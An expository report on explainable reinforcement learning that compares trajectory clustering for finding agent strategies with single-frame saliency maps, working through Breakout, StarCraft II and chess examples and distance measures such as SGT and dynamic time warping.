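# Clustering agent trajectories to find strategies in reinforcement learning, compared with single-frame explanation

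## Agents, episodes and strategies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers assign to outcomes. The trained program, called an agent, is usually a neural network. It may play a game or steer a robot very well, but people may still be unable to tell how it does so. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain this behavior. Some explain a single decision, often with a saliency map, a heat map over the image that the agent has just received. Others record many complete runs and use clustering algorithms to group similar runs or parts of runs. If clustering works, each group corresponds to a strategy, a way of playing that no single frame shows.

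### One game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard terms for a task like this. The agent is what learns and chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside it, which here is the game. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state.

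In the Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, a version of the game packaged for research, the agent normally receives a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and has four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. The environment repeats each chosen action for four frames. The agent has five lives and must fire to serve the ball at the start of each one. If it never fires, it earns no reward and the game never ends. Each destroyed brick brings a reward that depends on the brick's colour.

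Strictly speaking, a state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A single frame of Breakout is only an observation, meaning partial information about the state, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Much of the literature on Atari agents still calls the frame a state.

The rewards after step $t$ add up to the return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T,$$

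where $T$ is the last step. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that points soon count for more than the same points late. Training aims at a high expected return, which is not the same as a high next reward. A value estimate is a forecast of the return: $V(s)$ from state $s$ onwards, or $Q(s,a)$ if the agent first takes action $a$ there. When the ball is dropping towards the left corner, neither left nor right earns anything at the next step, yet a well-trained agent's estimate for "left" should be much the higher.

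The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. An episode is one run of the task, here from the first serve to the loss of the last life. The environment then resets to a standard starting state or to one drawn from a range of starting states. The record of an episode, $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \dots$, is its trajectory, which some papers call a trace or a rollout.

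Rewards specify which outcomes score, but not how an agent should reach them. In Breakout, for example, an agent scores points by breaking bricks. It can clear the wall evenly, or break through in one place and let the ball bounce around behind the wall.

### Strategy and policy

In this report, a strategy is a recurring way of carrying out a task that shows over many steps. It is a pattern in the behavior that comes from a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and one policy can produce several strategies.

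That sounds odd for a deterministic policy, and in one case it is false. Atari games are entirely deterministic, as the Farama Foundation notes in its general documentation, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. If a deterministic policy plays such a game from a fixed start, every episode is identical, and an analyst who clustered a thousand episodes would be clustering copies of one. The current research version of Breakout supplies the necessary variation by repeating the agent's previous action, with probability 0.25, in place of the one it has just chosen. In other tasks, the starting state varies.

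The same policy can behave very differently depending on how an episode starts, as a hand-written policy for the video game StarCraft II shows. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) set up a combat task in which an army has to destroy an enemy command centre. Each episode begins on a new, randomly generated map. Terrain blocks each of three lanes with probability one half, and artillery guards the command centre half the time. The map also has two side buildings, out of four possible types, which give reinforcements or nothing to an army that captures them. The policy is a fixed list of six rules in order of priority. If the middle lane is open and the command centre is unguarded, the army attacks the command centre directly. On other maps, the army first captures a side building called a Starport and receives aircraft.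 The aircraft then fly over the terrain and destroy the command centre without the rest of the army, since no enemy unit in the task can shoot them down.

The Starport plan is not in any one of the six rules. One rule sends the army to a Starport whose guard it can beat. Another, higher in the list, sends aircraft to the command centre whenever the army has some. The plan appears only when one follows an episode through both, and an observer who examined the decision to attack the Starport would find a rule about relative strength and no trace of the command centre. (Different starts are not quite the only cause of variety here, because the game engine adds a little randomness to how individual units fight.)

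With a stochastic policy even the start can stay the same. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) concerns language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning, where one prompt can lead to many different solutions. Its definition of a strategy is formal. For each pair of trajectories $i$ and $j$ a number $K_{ij}$ measures how the two interact when training updates the policy. Trajectory $j$ belongs to the strategy of trajectory $i$ if $K_{ij} > 0$ and if the two have nearly the same interactions with all the other trajectories under study:

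$$\sup_k |K_{ik} - K_{jk}| \le \epsilon \cdot \sup_{a,b} |K_{ab}|.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the groups of correct answers that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave to mathematics problems corresponded to distinct solution methods, as classified by a second language model. The grouping itself does not use what the solutions look like.

Sequeira and colleagues instead define a strategy as an agent's overarching objective, and tactics as the concrete actions that serve it under given conditions. That definition assumes intent, and whether clusters can reveal intent is better left open at the start. The looser definition, by recurring behaviour, also has a drawback, because it counts two different rules as one strategy if they produce the same behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Autonomous Microrobot Navigation and Intervention in Simulated Blood Capillaries* (2026), for example, some simulated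 robots swim up to a source, sit there until the current carries them off, and then swim back. Whether a robot idles or rotates while it drifts makes no practical difference. Because different strategies need not leave distinguishable trajectories, the researchers analysed and clustered the learned networks directly, and found 11 groups.

### Three scopes of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they aim to explain a single action, a sequence of actions, or the policy.

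When a single action is the problem, the right tool is an explanation of why the agent took that action in that situation. *STACHE* (2025) gives the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well and then turns into a wall. It splits the question into how stable the decision was and what smallest change to the situation would have altered it.

An explanation of one episode shows how the agent's actions led to the result. In Breakout, someone might ask which moves lost the agent its third life. Saulières describes, for example, a 2021 method that marks the steps in a game of Pong that mattered most to the agent's defeat.

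An explanation of the policy describes what the agent tends to do and under what conditions, so it has to cover the range of situations the agent meets.

Most of the literature uses two terms, local for a particular decision and global for the policy as a whole. *TREX* (2026) and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) both use them this way. So do Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) when they introduce explainable machine learning in general in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's. Neither term fits an episode, which is longer than a decision and much narrower than a policy. Saulières, who covered the literature up to 2024, counted only 13 works that explain sequences, the fewest for any of his three targets. The figure depends somewhat on how he classified the works, since he placed another 13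 that select informative sequences to show to a user under the policy because their purpose is to give an overview.

A global explanation of a policy needs many episodes, from varied starts, and some account of how often each kind of behaviour occurs and what triggers it. In the StarCraft example, if the draws for the middle lane and the artillery are independent, the conditions for an immediate direct attack hold at the start of about one episode in four. A person who watched only one of those episodes would understand it completely but know nothing about the Starport. Clustering is useful in practice because nobody can watch ten thousand episodes attentively. Milani and colleagues list cluster extraction among the policy-level methods, a category they called less studied but important.

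### What clustering does

Suppose a researcher has a thousand recorded games of Breakout and no labels for them. She describes each game by a few numbers, such as the share of bricks cleared from the left edge, the middle and the right edge in the first minute. She then chooses a way to measure the distance between games, such as the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers, and an algorithm groups games that are close together. The algorithm doesn't label the groups, so she has to examine the games in each one to work out what they have in common, which may be very little.

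The groups depend heavily on which numbers describe each game and how the distance between games is measured. Describing each game by its final score alone would separate good games from bad ones, and could put two entirely different ways of playing in the same group. Grouping by score and grouping by style of play are both valid, but they answer different questions. A claim that an agent "has four strategies" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the games were described and compared.

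The items in a cluster can be smaller than whole games. The smallest useful item is a state, and groups of states show what kinds of situation an agent passes through. *ORCAID* (2026) recorded a trained policy's trajectories and grouped the observed states with k-means, a common algorithm that sorts items around a chosen number of centres. The purpose was to even out the data for a simpler model of the policy, which had little to do with strategy. Agents visit some regions, such as those near the start, far more often than others, so each crowded region was replaced by its centre.

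A researcher can also cluster activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for a given input. Two screens that look different to a person may then be grouped together because the network processes them similarly. Zahavy and colleagues clustered the activations of an Atari-playing network in 2016. Saulières describes their work as the first of its small group.

A segment is a stretch of consecutive steps, longer than a single state and shorter than an episode. Splitting episodes into segments gives more items to cluster. The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) split 717 trajectories into about 24,000 sub-trajectories before clustering.

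Whole trajectories come closest to the idea of a strategy, but they are hard to compare because episodes differ in length. *IxDRL* (2023) computed several measures at every step of its Breakout games and averaged each over the game, which makes any two games comparable but discards the order of events. *Learning from the Test* (2026) keeps the order by using dynamic time warping, a distance measured after stretching or compressing two sequences to align them as closely as possible.

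All of this concerns agents that have finished training. It differs from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where, as Saulières explains, training produces a separate low-level policy for each sub-task and a high-level policy that selects among them. The designers of a hierarchical agent divide its behaviour into skills from the start, whereas an analyst who clusters an ordinary agent's behaviour has to find out whether it divides into skills at all.

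### The steps of the method

Studies differ in almost every detail, but the work falls into five steps.

1. Record. Run the trained policy for many episodes from varied starts, and save the states and actions, along with activations and value estimates if the analysis will need them.

2. Represent. Turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that allows comparison. Sequeira and colleagues first translated the raw game into yes-or-no features, such as whether a friendly unit was under attack, and then computed how often features occurred and which actions tended to follow which. Anything left out at this step is gone for good. If the record of a Breakout game has no ball position in it, no algorithm will recover a strategy that depends on where the ball went.

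3. Group. Choose a distance, an algorithm and, directly or indirectly, a number of groups. That number is rarely a plain fact about the agent. In *IxDRL* the best partition by the researchers' chosen score had 14 clusters, and they presented 5 because these struck a better balance between the number and the size of the groups. In *Learning from the Test* the count fell steadily as the researchers loosened the threshold for merging, and a simulated two-legged walker still showed hundreds of patterns at the loosest setting.

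4. Describe. Say what the members of a group have in common. Some researchers watch the videos. Sequeira and colleagues had a program search for logical formulas that link a condition, an action and a goal, and it favoured those that the agent's episodes satisfied much more often than the episodes of an agent acting at random.

5. Test. Check the description against something that could prove it wrong. A policy with known rules is one such check, and it is the reason the StarCraft team wrote one by hand before they turned to a trained network. More data is another. When the team behind *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* went from 60 trajectories to 250, three of the behaviours that they had found in the clusters were still there, and one had disappeared.

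## What a single-frame explanation shows and where it stops

A saliency map, unlike clustering, needs only the network's input at one moment. For many Atari agents, that input is a stack of the last four frames, which shows a ball's direction as well as its position.

### The gradient

A network that plays Breakout turns pixel values into a few output numbers. Depending on how it learned, these are scores that it converts into action probabilities, or value estimates for each action. To explain a move to the left, an analyst takes the output for "left", $f(x)$, where $x$ is the list of all pixel values, and computes

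$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

for every pixel $i$. This is the rate at which the output for "left" would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training, gives all the derivatives at once, so the method is cheap. The analyst then colours each pixel by the size of its derivative.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found such maps hard to interpret because the gradient can point to changes with no physical meaning. An image altered in that direction soon stops looking like a frame the game could display.

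### Blurring a patch

Their alternative was to remove some information from the frame and measure how much the output changes. They make a blurred copy $B_t$ of the frame $I_t$ and choose a location $(i,j)$. A mask $M_{ij}$ has weights near 1 at that location, which fall towards 0 with distance. The altered frame is a mixture of the sharp and the blurred one,

$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t),$$

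where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the ball happens to be at $(i,j)$, it dissolves into a smear, and the network has less to go on about where the ball is. The saliency of the location is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of scores for all actions, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only frame $t$ altered. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down, about 256 places on their 80 by 80 input, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the screen. Applying the same procedure to the value estimate instead of the action scores gives a second map, which shows what the predicted return depends on.

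In Pong, their agent often won with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map marked its paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against an opponent that always behaves the same way.

### SARFA

The blur formula adds up changes over all actions, so a part of the input can score highly without having much to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever White plays. They also mark a black pawn on c6, whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't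 change the value of the chosen move.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), filters out both effects. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the position, and $s'$ the position with one feature removed. The first quantity is how far the removal lowers the standing of $\hat a$ relative to the other actions:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad \text{where } P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

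If removing a piece lowers every value by the same amount, the change cancels in the fraction and $\Delta p$ is zero. Removing the white queen therefore adds nothing to $\Delta p$, at least to the extent that its loss lowers the value of all moves equally.

The second quantity deals with the pawn. SARFA leaves out $\hat a$, computes the same kind of fractions for the remaining actions before and after the removal, and measures how far the two sets differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical. The final score combines the two quantities:

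$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

$S$ is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. For example, with $\Delta p = 0.5$, a small disturbance of the other actions ($D_{KL} = 0.1$) gives $S \approx 0.65$, and a large one ($D_{KL} = 4$) gives $S \approx 0.29$.

Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000 fifteen puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. The comparison included a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues, which scores a piece by how much removing it lowers the value of the chosen move.

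| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

In the paper's table, players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, although the text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none. In a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

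Both tests measure whether a map is useful or plausible to people, but not whether it is true of the agent, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) pointed out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Huber and colleagues tested this in two ways, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. In the first test, they scrambled the network's weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer, which should change a faithful map a lot. Scrambling the output layer had little effect on the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues, although that layer has the most direct influence on the decision. This happened because the map's formula sums over all actions. When the formula used only the chosen action, the map became far more sensitive to the scrambling.

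The second test started from a fully obscured frame and uncovered the pixels in the order of importance that the map gave. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. SARFA did best when the output was the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives, while blacking out patches did best when the output was an estimate of how good the situation was overall. But these results held only when the test obscured pixels in a way that suited the map. Maps made with black patches did well when the hidden pixels were black and poorly when they were random noise. No method did best in every case, so readers of a saliency map need to know which output it explains and what replaced the hidden pixels.

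### Testing the stories people tell about maps

By 2019 many papers had used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 of them. Forty claims (87%) went beyond what the agent was attending to and gave a reason for its behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with any further experiment. The untested claims included the conclusion about Pong and a claim that an agent playing Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues thought no experiment could refute the Seaquest claim.

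Atrey and colleagues proposed writing each claim in a fixed form: some concept is salient, the agent has therefore learned some representation, and this results in some behaviour. A researcher can then change the situation in a way that should leave the concept intact and check whether the saliency follows it. For this they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can place every object and let the game draw the new screen. Blurring pixels is unsuitable because it produces images that the game never would.

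The best-known claim was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. In one frame, the gap in the bricks was strongly salient, which seemed to support the claim. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks left to right, then mirrored the ball and paddle too. The saliency did not move with the tunnel, as it should have if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels. They got a similar result when they shifted the bricks sideways, with the tunnel less salient after a shift to the left and more salient after a shift to the right.

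Two more tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, so perhaps the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and followed the first 1,000 steps over 50 samples. These changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. These correlations are weak, although all but one are described as insignificant in the main text while the appendix reports very small p-values for three of the four.

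The other hypothesis was that enemies become salient as they come closer, as they seem to when one watches the maps. When the researchers moved salient enemies nearer or further away, they found almost no relation between distance and saliency. The correlation for each enemy was at most 0.063 in absolute value with the object-based maps and 0.132 with the blur maps.

The maps may still have been right about which pixels mattered in these experiments. In Amidar the score was salient, and tampering with it did hurt the agent. The inference from "these pixels affect the output" to a general concept such as "tunnel" or "nearby danger" failed. The tunnel experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it leaves open whether the agent had a tunnelling strategy. An agent that always tunnels on the same side does not need to recognise a tunnel on the other, and it might still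 count as having a tunnelling strategy in the games it actually plays.

### Two episodes with the same frame

Even if the map is faithful and nobody over-interprets it, the way it is made limits what it can reveal about strategy.

Let a policy receive only the current stack of frames, $x_t$. Its output depends on $x_t$ and on the trained weights $\theta$, and so does any map computed from that output, which we can write as $S_\theta(x_t)$. If another episode reaches the same stack at some step $t'$, then

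$$x_t = x'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; S_\theta(x_t) = S_\theta(x'_{t'}).$$

A single-frame explanation depends only on the current frame, not on what happened earlier in the episode or what happens next. In one game of Breakout, the agent may have worked steadily at the left-hand column for a minute, while in another a few lucky bounces removed the same bricks. If the two games reach the same screen, the maps explaining that screen will be identical.

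*RewardFlow* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that successful and failed trajectories for the same task can pass through the same intermediate states. Atari games that have diverged probably reach an identical frame much less often, because the screen shows every missing brick and every point scored. The argument is weaker for frames that are only similar, since a network may react quite differently to a small change.

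If the policy sees only $x_t$, it chooses its next action with the same probabilities in both games. Nothing inside the agent differs at that moment, so the map doesn't seem to be missing a hidden plan. The games differ in their sequence of steps, so no refinement of a single-step map, including SARFA, will show the difference. Puri and colleagues note that a situation-specific explanation like theirs gives no direct insight into how the model behaves in general.

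Looking at many maps in a row is another matter. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos, and in one Breakout game they saw the value map suddenly mark the far left of the wall and stay there for about 70 frames, until the tunnel was finished. They had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early on. That is an observation about strategy, but it came from comparing many frames, and the people watching had to decide which frames belonged together. (Other researchers have left this to an algorithm and clustered the maps.)

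### Policies with memory

The agents in those videos had a memory in the form of an LSTM layer, which carries a list of numbers $h$ from one step to the next. The network's output therefore depends on both the current frame $I_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, which summarizes all earlier frames. Two episodes can show the same frame but have different maps if their values of $h_{t-1}$ differ. The argument holds only if both the frame and the memory are the same.

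Memory also weakens the reply to the objection. An agent with memory could be in the middle of something that the screen does not show, and a map of the screen might miss it. The blur formula alters only frame $t$, so it shows which parts of that frame matter given the agent's memory, but not which past events shaped that memory.

Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the role of memory directly. They shrank the numbers stored in the agent's memory by 1% at each step and recorded how much the policy changed. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, but they saw no clear pattern in Space Invaders. They called the result preliminary because an agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at such a moment. Atrey and colleagues tested only agents without memory and expected repeated interventions not to work well on agents with memory.

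### What a map can show and a cluster of behaviour cannot

Two agents can behave alike for entirely different reasons. Greydanus and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks to imitate an expert player, with a few "hint pixels" added at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. A control group saw random values in those pixels. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games tested, because the first group attended to the hints.

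Clustering recordings of the play would have helped an analyst little, because the two groups didn't differ in behaviour. Clustering activations might have separated the groups, but that alone would not have identified the hint pixels.

The maps also helped non-experts. Before seeing them, 48.4% of 31 surveyed students judged the hint-reading Breakout agent to have the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the control agent. With the maps, 25.8% chose the hint-reading agent and 58.1% chose the control agent.

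More recent work has checked saliency against behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues had asked. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared four common training algorithms on Breakout, with ten agents for each. They added up the saliency inside each object on the screen and averaged it over a fixed set of 50 frames. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn value estimates for actions, ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. For A2C and PPO, which learn action probabilities directly, the share was about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display and the colour of the wall, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect on any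 of them.

QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so its weakness did not show in its scores. It would hardly have shown in a cluster of ordinary games either, because the bricks never change colour in those games. Still, Beylier and colleagues do not treat the profile by itself as proof that a policy uses what it attends to, which is why they ran the colour test. The profile also averages over frames, so it describes what a policy depends on in general but not the order of events.

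### Longer range without clusters

Some researchers have tried to explain longer stretches of behaviour without forming groups. An early example is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. As *TREX* describes it, the method finds important states in an agent's run and shows each one together with the states and actions around it. A state counts as important when the choice of action matters a great deal there, in other words when the gap between the best and the worst action is wide:

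$$\Delta Q(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extend this from moments to whole trajectories. They multiply the gap at each step by a second factor $R(s,a)$ and average over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \Delta Q(s)\, R(s,a).$$

The best-performing of several versions of $R$ uses the value estimate of the current state relative to that of the final state, as a rough sign of how close the agent is to its goal. The method selects the trajectory with the best outcome from the top-ranked ones. At each step along that trajectory, it replaces the agent's action with a different one and lets the policy continue from there. If every alternative ends worse, the user can see why the agent went this way and not another.

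The experiments used trajectories collected throughout training, so they included good and bad runs. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the five trajectories ranked highest by the new score earned 207 points on average and took 319 steps. The five ranked highest by $\Delta Q$ alone earned 117 points and reached the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, the difference was slight: 68.8 steps for the new score and 70.0 for $\Delta Q$. In both tasks, all detours from the trajectory chosen by the new score did worse than the original, whereas some detours from the one chosen by $\Delta Q$ did better.

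This explains a sequence without needing a distance measure between trajectories or a preset number of groups. But Clifford and colleagues concede that it is less useful after training, because a fully trained agent's trajectories are nearly all of the same quality. Those are the trajectories in which one would look for the agent's strategies. If an agent has two equally good ways of landing, the ranking may put them side by side or fill the top five places with one of them, and either way the user would not learn that there are two.

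## Turning an episode into something that can be compared

To find out whether an agent has two ways of landing a spacecraft, an analyst needs to measure how different two landings are. Ordinary distance measures compare two lists entry by entry, which requires lists of equal length, but episodes vary in length. In *IxDRL*, for example, each Breakout recording ended when the agent lost a life. The recordings in one group lasted 166 steps, and those in another lasted 2,879 on average.

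Researchers either summarise each episode in a fixed-length list or align two episodes before comparing them. They do this because cutting every episode to the length of the shortest would throw away most of the long games, and padding the short ones with blanks would make the distance depend mostly on the blanks. Summarising and aligning both keep some differences between episodes and erase others.

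### Three short episodes

An example small enough to compute by hand shows how much depends on this step. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and an analyst has recorded three episodes of six steps each:

- E1 = AAABBB
- E2 = BBBAAA
- E3 = AAAABB

Whether E1 is more like E2 or E3 depends on what the analyst wants to know. If A means moving towards a side building and B means attacking the command centre, E1 and E3 follow the same plan, with E3 switching one step later, while E2 reverses it. If A means firing an engine and B means coasting, and the analyst is interested in fuel, E1 and E2 are alike because they use the same amount, while E3 uses a different amount.

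### Feature counts

The simplest summary counts how often each feature occurs, where a feature is anything that either holds or doesn't hold at a given step. Sequeira and colleagues use a discounted version,

$$\psi_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t f_i^t,$$

where $f_i^t$ is 1 if feature $i$ holds at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ these are plain counts. E1 and E2 both become (3, 3), and E3 becomes (4, 2). The distance between E1 and E2 is 0, while the distance between E1 and E3 is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. No clustering algorithm could separate E1 from E2 after this step.

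A smaller $\gamma$ gives early events more weight, which restores some information about time. Each of the two counts differs by $(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)(1-\gamma^3)$ between E1 and E2, and by $\gamma^3$ between E1 and E3. With $\gamma = 0.95$, E1 is still closer to E2 (0.58) than to E3 (1.21). The two distances are almost equal at $\gamma = 0.9$, and with $\gamma = 0.8$, E1 is closer to E3 (0.72) than to E2 (1.68).

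Discounted counts reflect when an event happened, but not which events came before it. If an agent waits twenty steps before carrying out the same manoeuvre, a discount of 0.9 shrinks that manoeuvre's contribution to about an eighth. But counts take little compute, are easy to read, and need only a record of the episode.

### The Sequence Graph Transform

Ranjan, Ebrahimi and Paynabar (2016), in *Sequence Graph Transform (SGT)*, proposed a summary that keeps order. They had in mind sequences of symbols such as web clicks or proteins. For every ordered pair of symbols $u$ and $v$, SGT finds all the places where $u$ comes before $v$, however far apart they are, and averages a weight that shrinks with the gap:

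$$\psi_{uv} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda_{uv}|} \sum_{(l,m) \in \Lambda_{uv}} e^{-\kappa (m-l)}.$$

Here $\Lambda_{uv}$ is the set of position pairs $(l,m)$ with $u$ at $l$, $v$ at $m$ and $l < m$. If there are no such pairs, the entry is 0. The setting $\kappa$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. With $\kappa = 1$, neighbouring steps have a weight of 0.368, steps two apart 0.135 and steps three apart 0.050.

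In E1, the As are at positions 1 to 3 and the Bs at positions 4 to 6. "A then A" occurs three times, with gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so its entry is

$$\frac{2e^{-1} + e^{-2}}{3} = 0.2904.$$

"B then B" has the same gaps and the same value. "A then B" occurs nine times: once with a gap of 1, twice with 2, three times with 3, twice with 4 and once with 5. Its entry is

$$\frac{e^{-1} + 2e^{-2} + 3e^{-3} + 2e^{-4} + e^{-5}}{9} = 0.0924.$$

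The same steps for the other two episodes give the full table.

| Pair | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | 0.2904 | 0.2904 | 0.2373 |
| A then B | 0.0924 | 0 | 0.0977 |
| B then A | 0 | 0.0924 | 0 |
| B then B | 0.2904 | 0.2904 | 0.3679 |

E1 and E2 differ only in the two middle rows, so their distance is $\sqrt{0.0924^2 + 0.0924^2} \approx 0.131$. The distance between E1 and E3 is $\sqrt{0.0530^2 + 0.0053^2 + 0.0775^2} \approx 0.094$. SGT therefore puts E1 closer to E3, which makes sense if the order of the actions matters.

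This result depends on $\kappa$, however. With $\kappa = 2$, E1 is closer to the reversed episode, E2 (distance 0.028), than to E3 (0.045). A larger $\kappa$ puts most of the weight on neighbouring steps. E1 has only one place where an A and a B are neighbours, and SGT averages that one contribution over nine pairs. E3 has a single pair of Bs next to each other, which gives it a much higher entry for "B then B" than E1.

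Rescaling can also reverse the result. Sequeira and colleagues rescale each entry so that its smallest value across all episodes becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, because they combine two kinds of summary with different units. Doing this to the table above gives 1.38 for E1 and E2 and 1.42 for E1 and E3. Three episodes are far too few for rescaling in practice, but the cause is general. Rescaling gives an entry that hardly varies as much influence as one that varies a lot.

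Sequeira and colleagues also had to adapt SGT, because many features can hold at the same step in StarCraft II. Their version uses pairs of features, so 100 symbols produce 10,000 entries. In early trials, they found no advantage in applying SGT to everything. They kept it for the agent's actions and used discounted counts for the conditions on the map, which separated the clusters better and required less computation.

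SGT records which events tend to follow which, over short and long ranges, but not when they happened. Averaging can hide a decisive sequence that occurred only once in a long episode. Longer episodes also contain more pairs with wide gaps, which lower the average. Ranjan and colleagues offer a second version that multiplies each entry by the episode's length, for cases where a short and a long sequence with the same pattern should count as similar. Sequeira and colleagues chose the version without this correction. Like counting, SGT needs only a record of the episode, but it works on symbols, so someone first has to divide positions and speeds into categories.

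### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) skips the summary and aligns two sequences directly. In the definition given by *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025), an alignment pairs the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other. In between it may pair one step with several steps of the other sequence, but it never moves backwards or skips a step. Each pair $(i,j)$ has a cost $c(i,j)$, usually the distance between the two states. The cheapest alignment up to that pair costs

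$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\},$$

and the distance between episodes of $M$ and $N$ steps is $D(M,N)$.

For the three strings, a pair of equal letters counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1. One alignment of E1 with E3 pairs the first two As of each string in order, then the third A of E1 with both the third and fourth As of E3. It then pairs the first B of each string, and the last two Bs of E1 with the last B of E3. Every pair matches, so the distance is 0.

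E1 and E2 are much harder to align. Aligning their As means first pairing E2's three opening Bs with As from E1, which adds 3 to the alignment cost. E1's three closing Bs can then pair only with As from E2, which adds another 3. Aligning the Bs instead also gives a total of 6, as does comparing the strings step by step.

E1 and E3 are different strings at distance 0 because DTW discards duration. The string AB is also at distance 0 from a hundred As followed by one B. If the time an agent waits before attacking is part of its strategy, DTW on a record like this will miss it. One remedy is a band, which allows only pairs with $|i-j| \le w$ and also reduces computation. But even with $w = 1$, E1 and E3 remain at distance 0.

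Researchers disagree about how well DTW handles episodes of unequal length. *Learning from the Test* uses DTW because it needs no padding, whereas *IxDRL* mentions it only as an option for episodes of similar length. The formula accepts any two lengths, but if a game of 166 steps is aligned with one of 2,879, each step of the short game must be matched to about 17 steps of the long one on average. The amount of computation is also a limit, because a thousand episodes of 250 steps form almost 500,000 pairs, and each pair needs 62,500 values of $D$ unless a band reduces the number.

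The analyst also has to decide what to align. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) computes one DTW distance on states and another on actions, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions.

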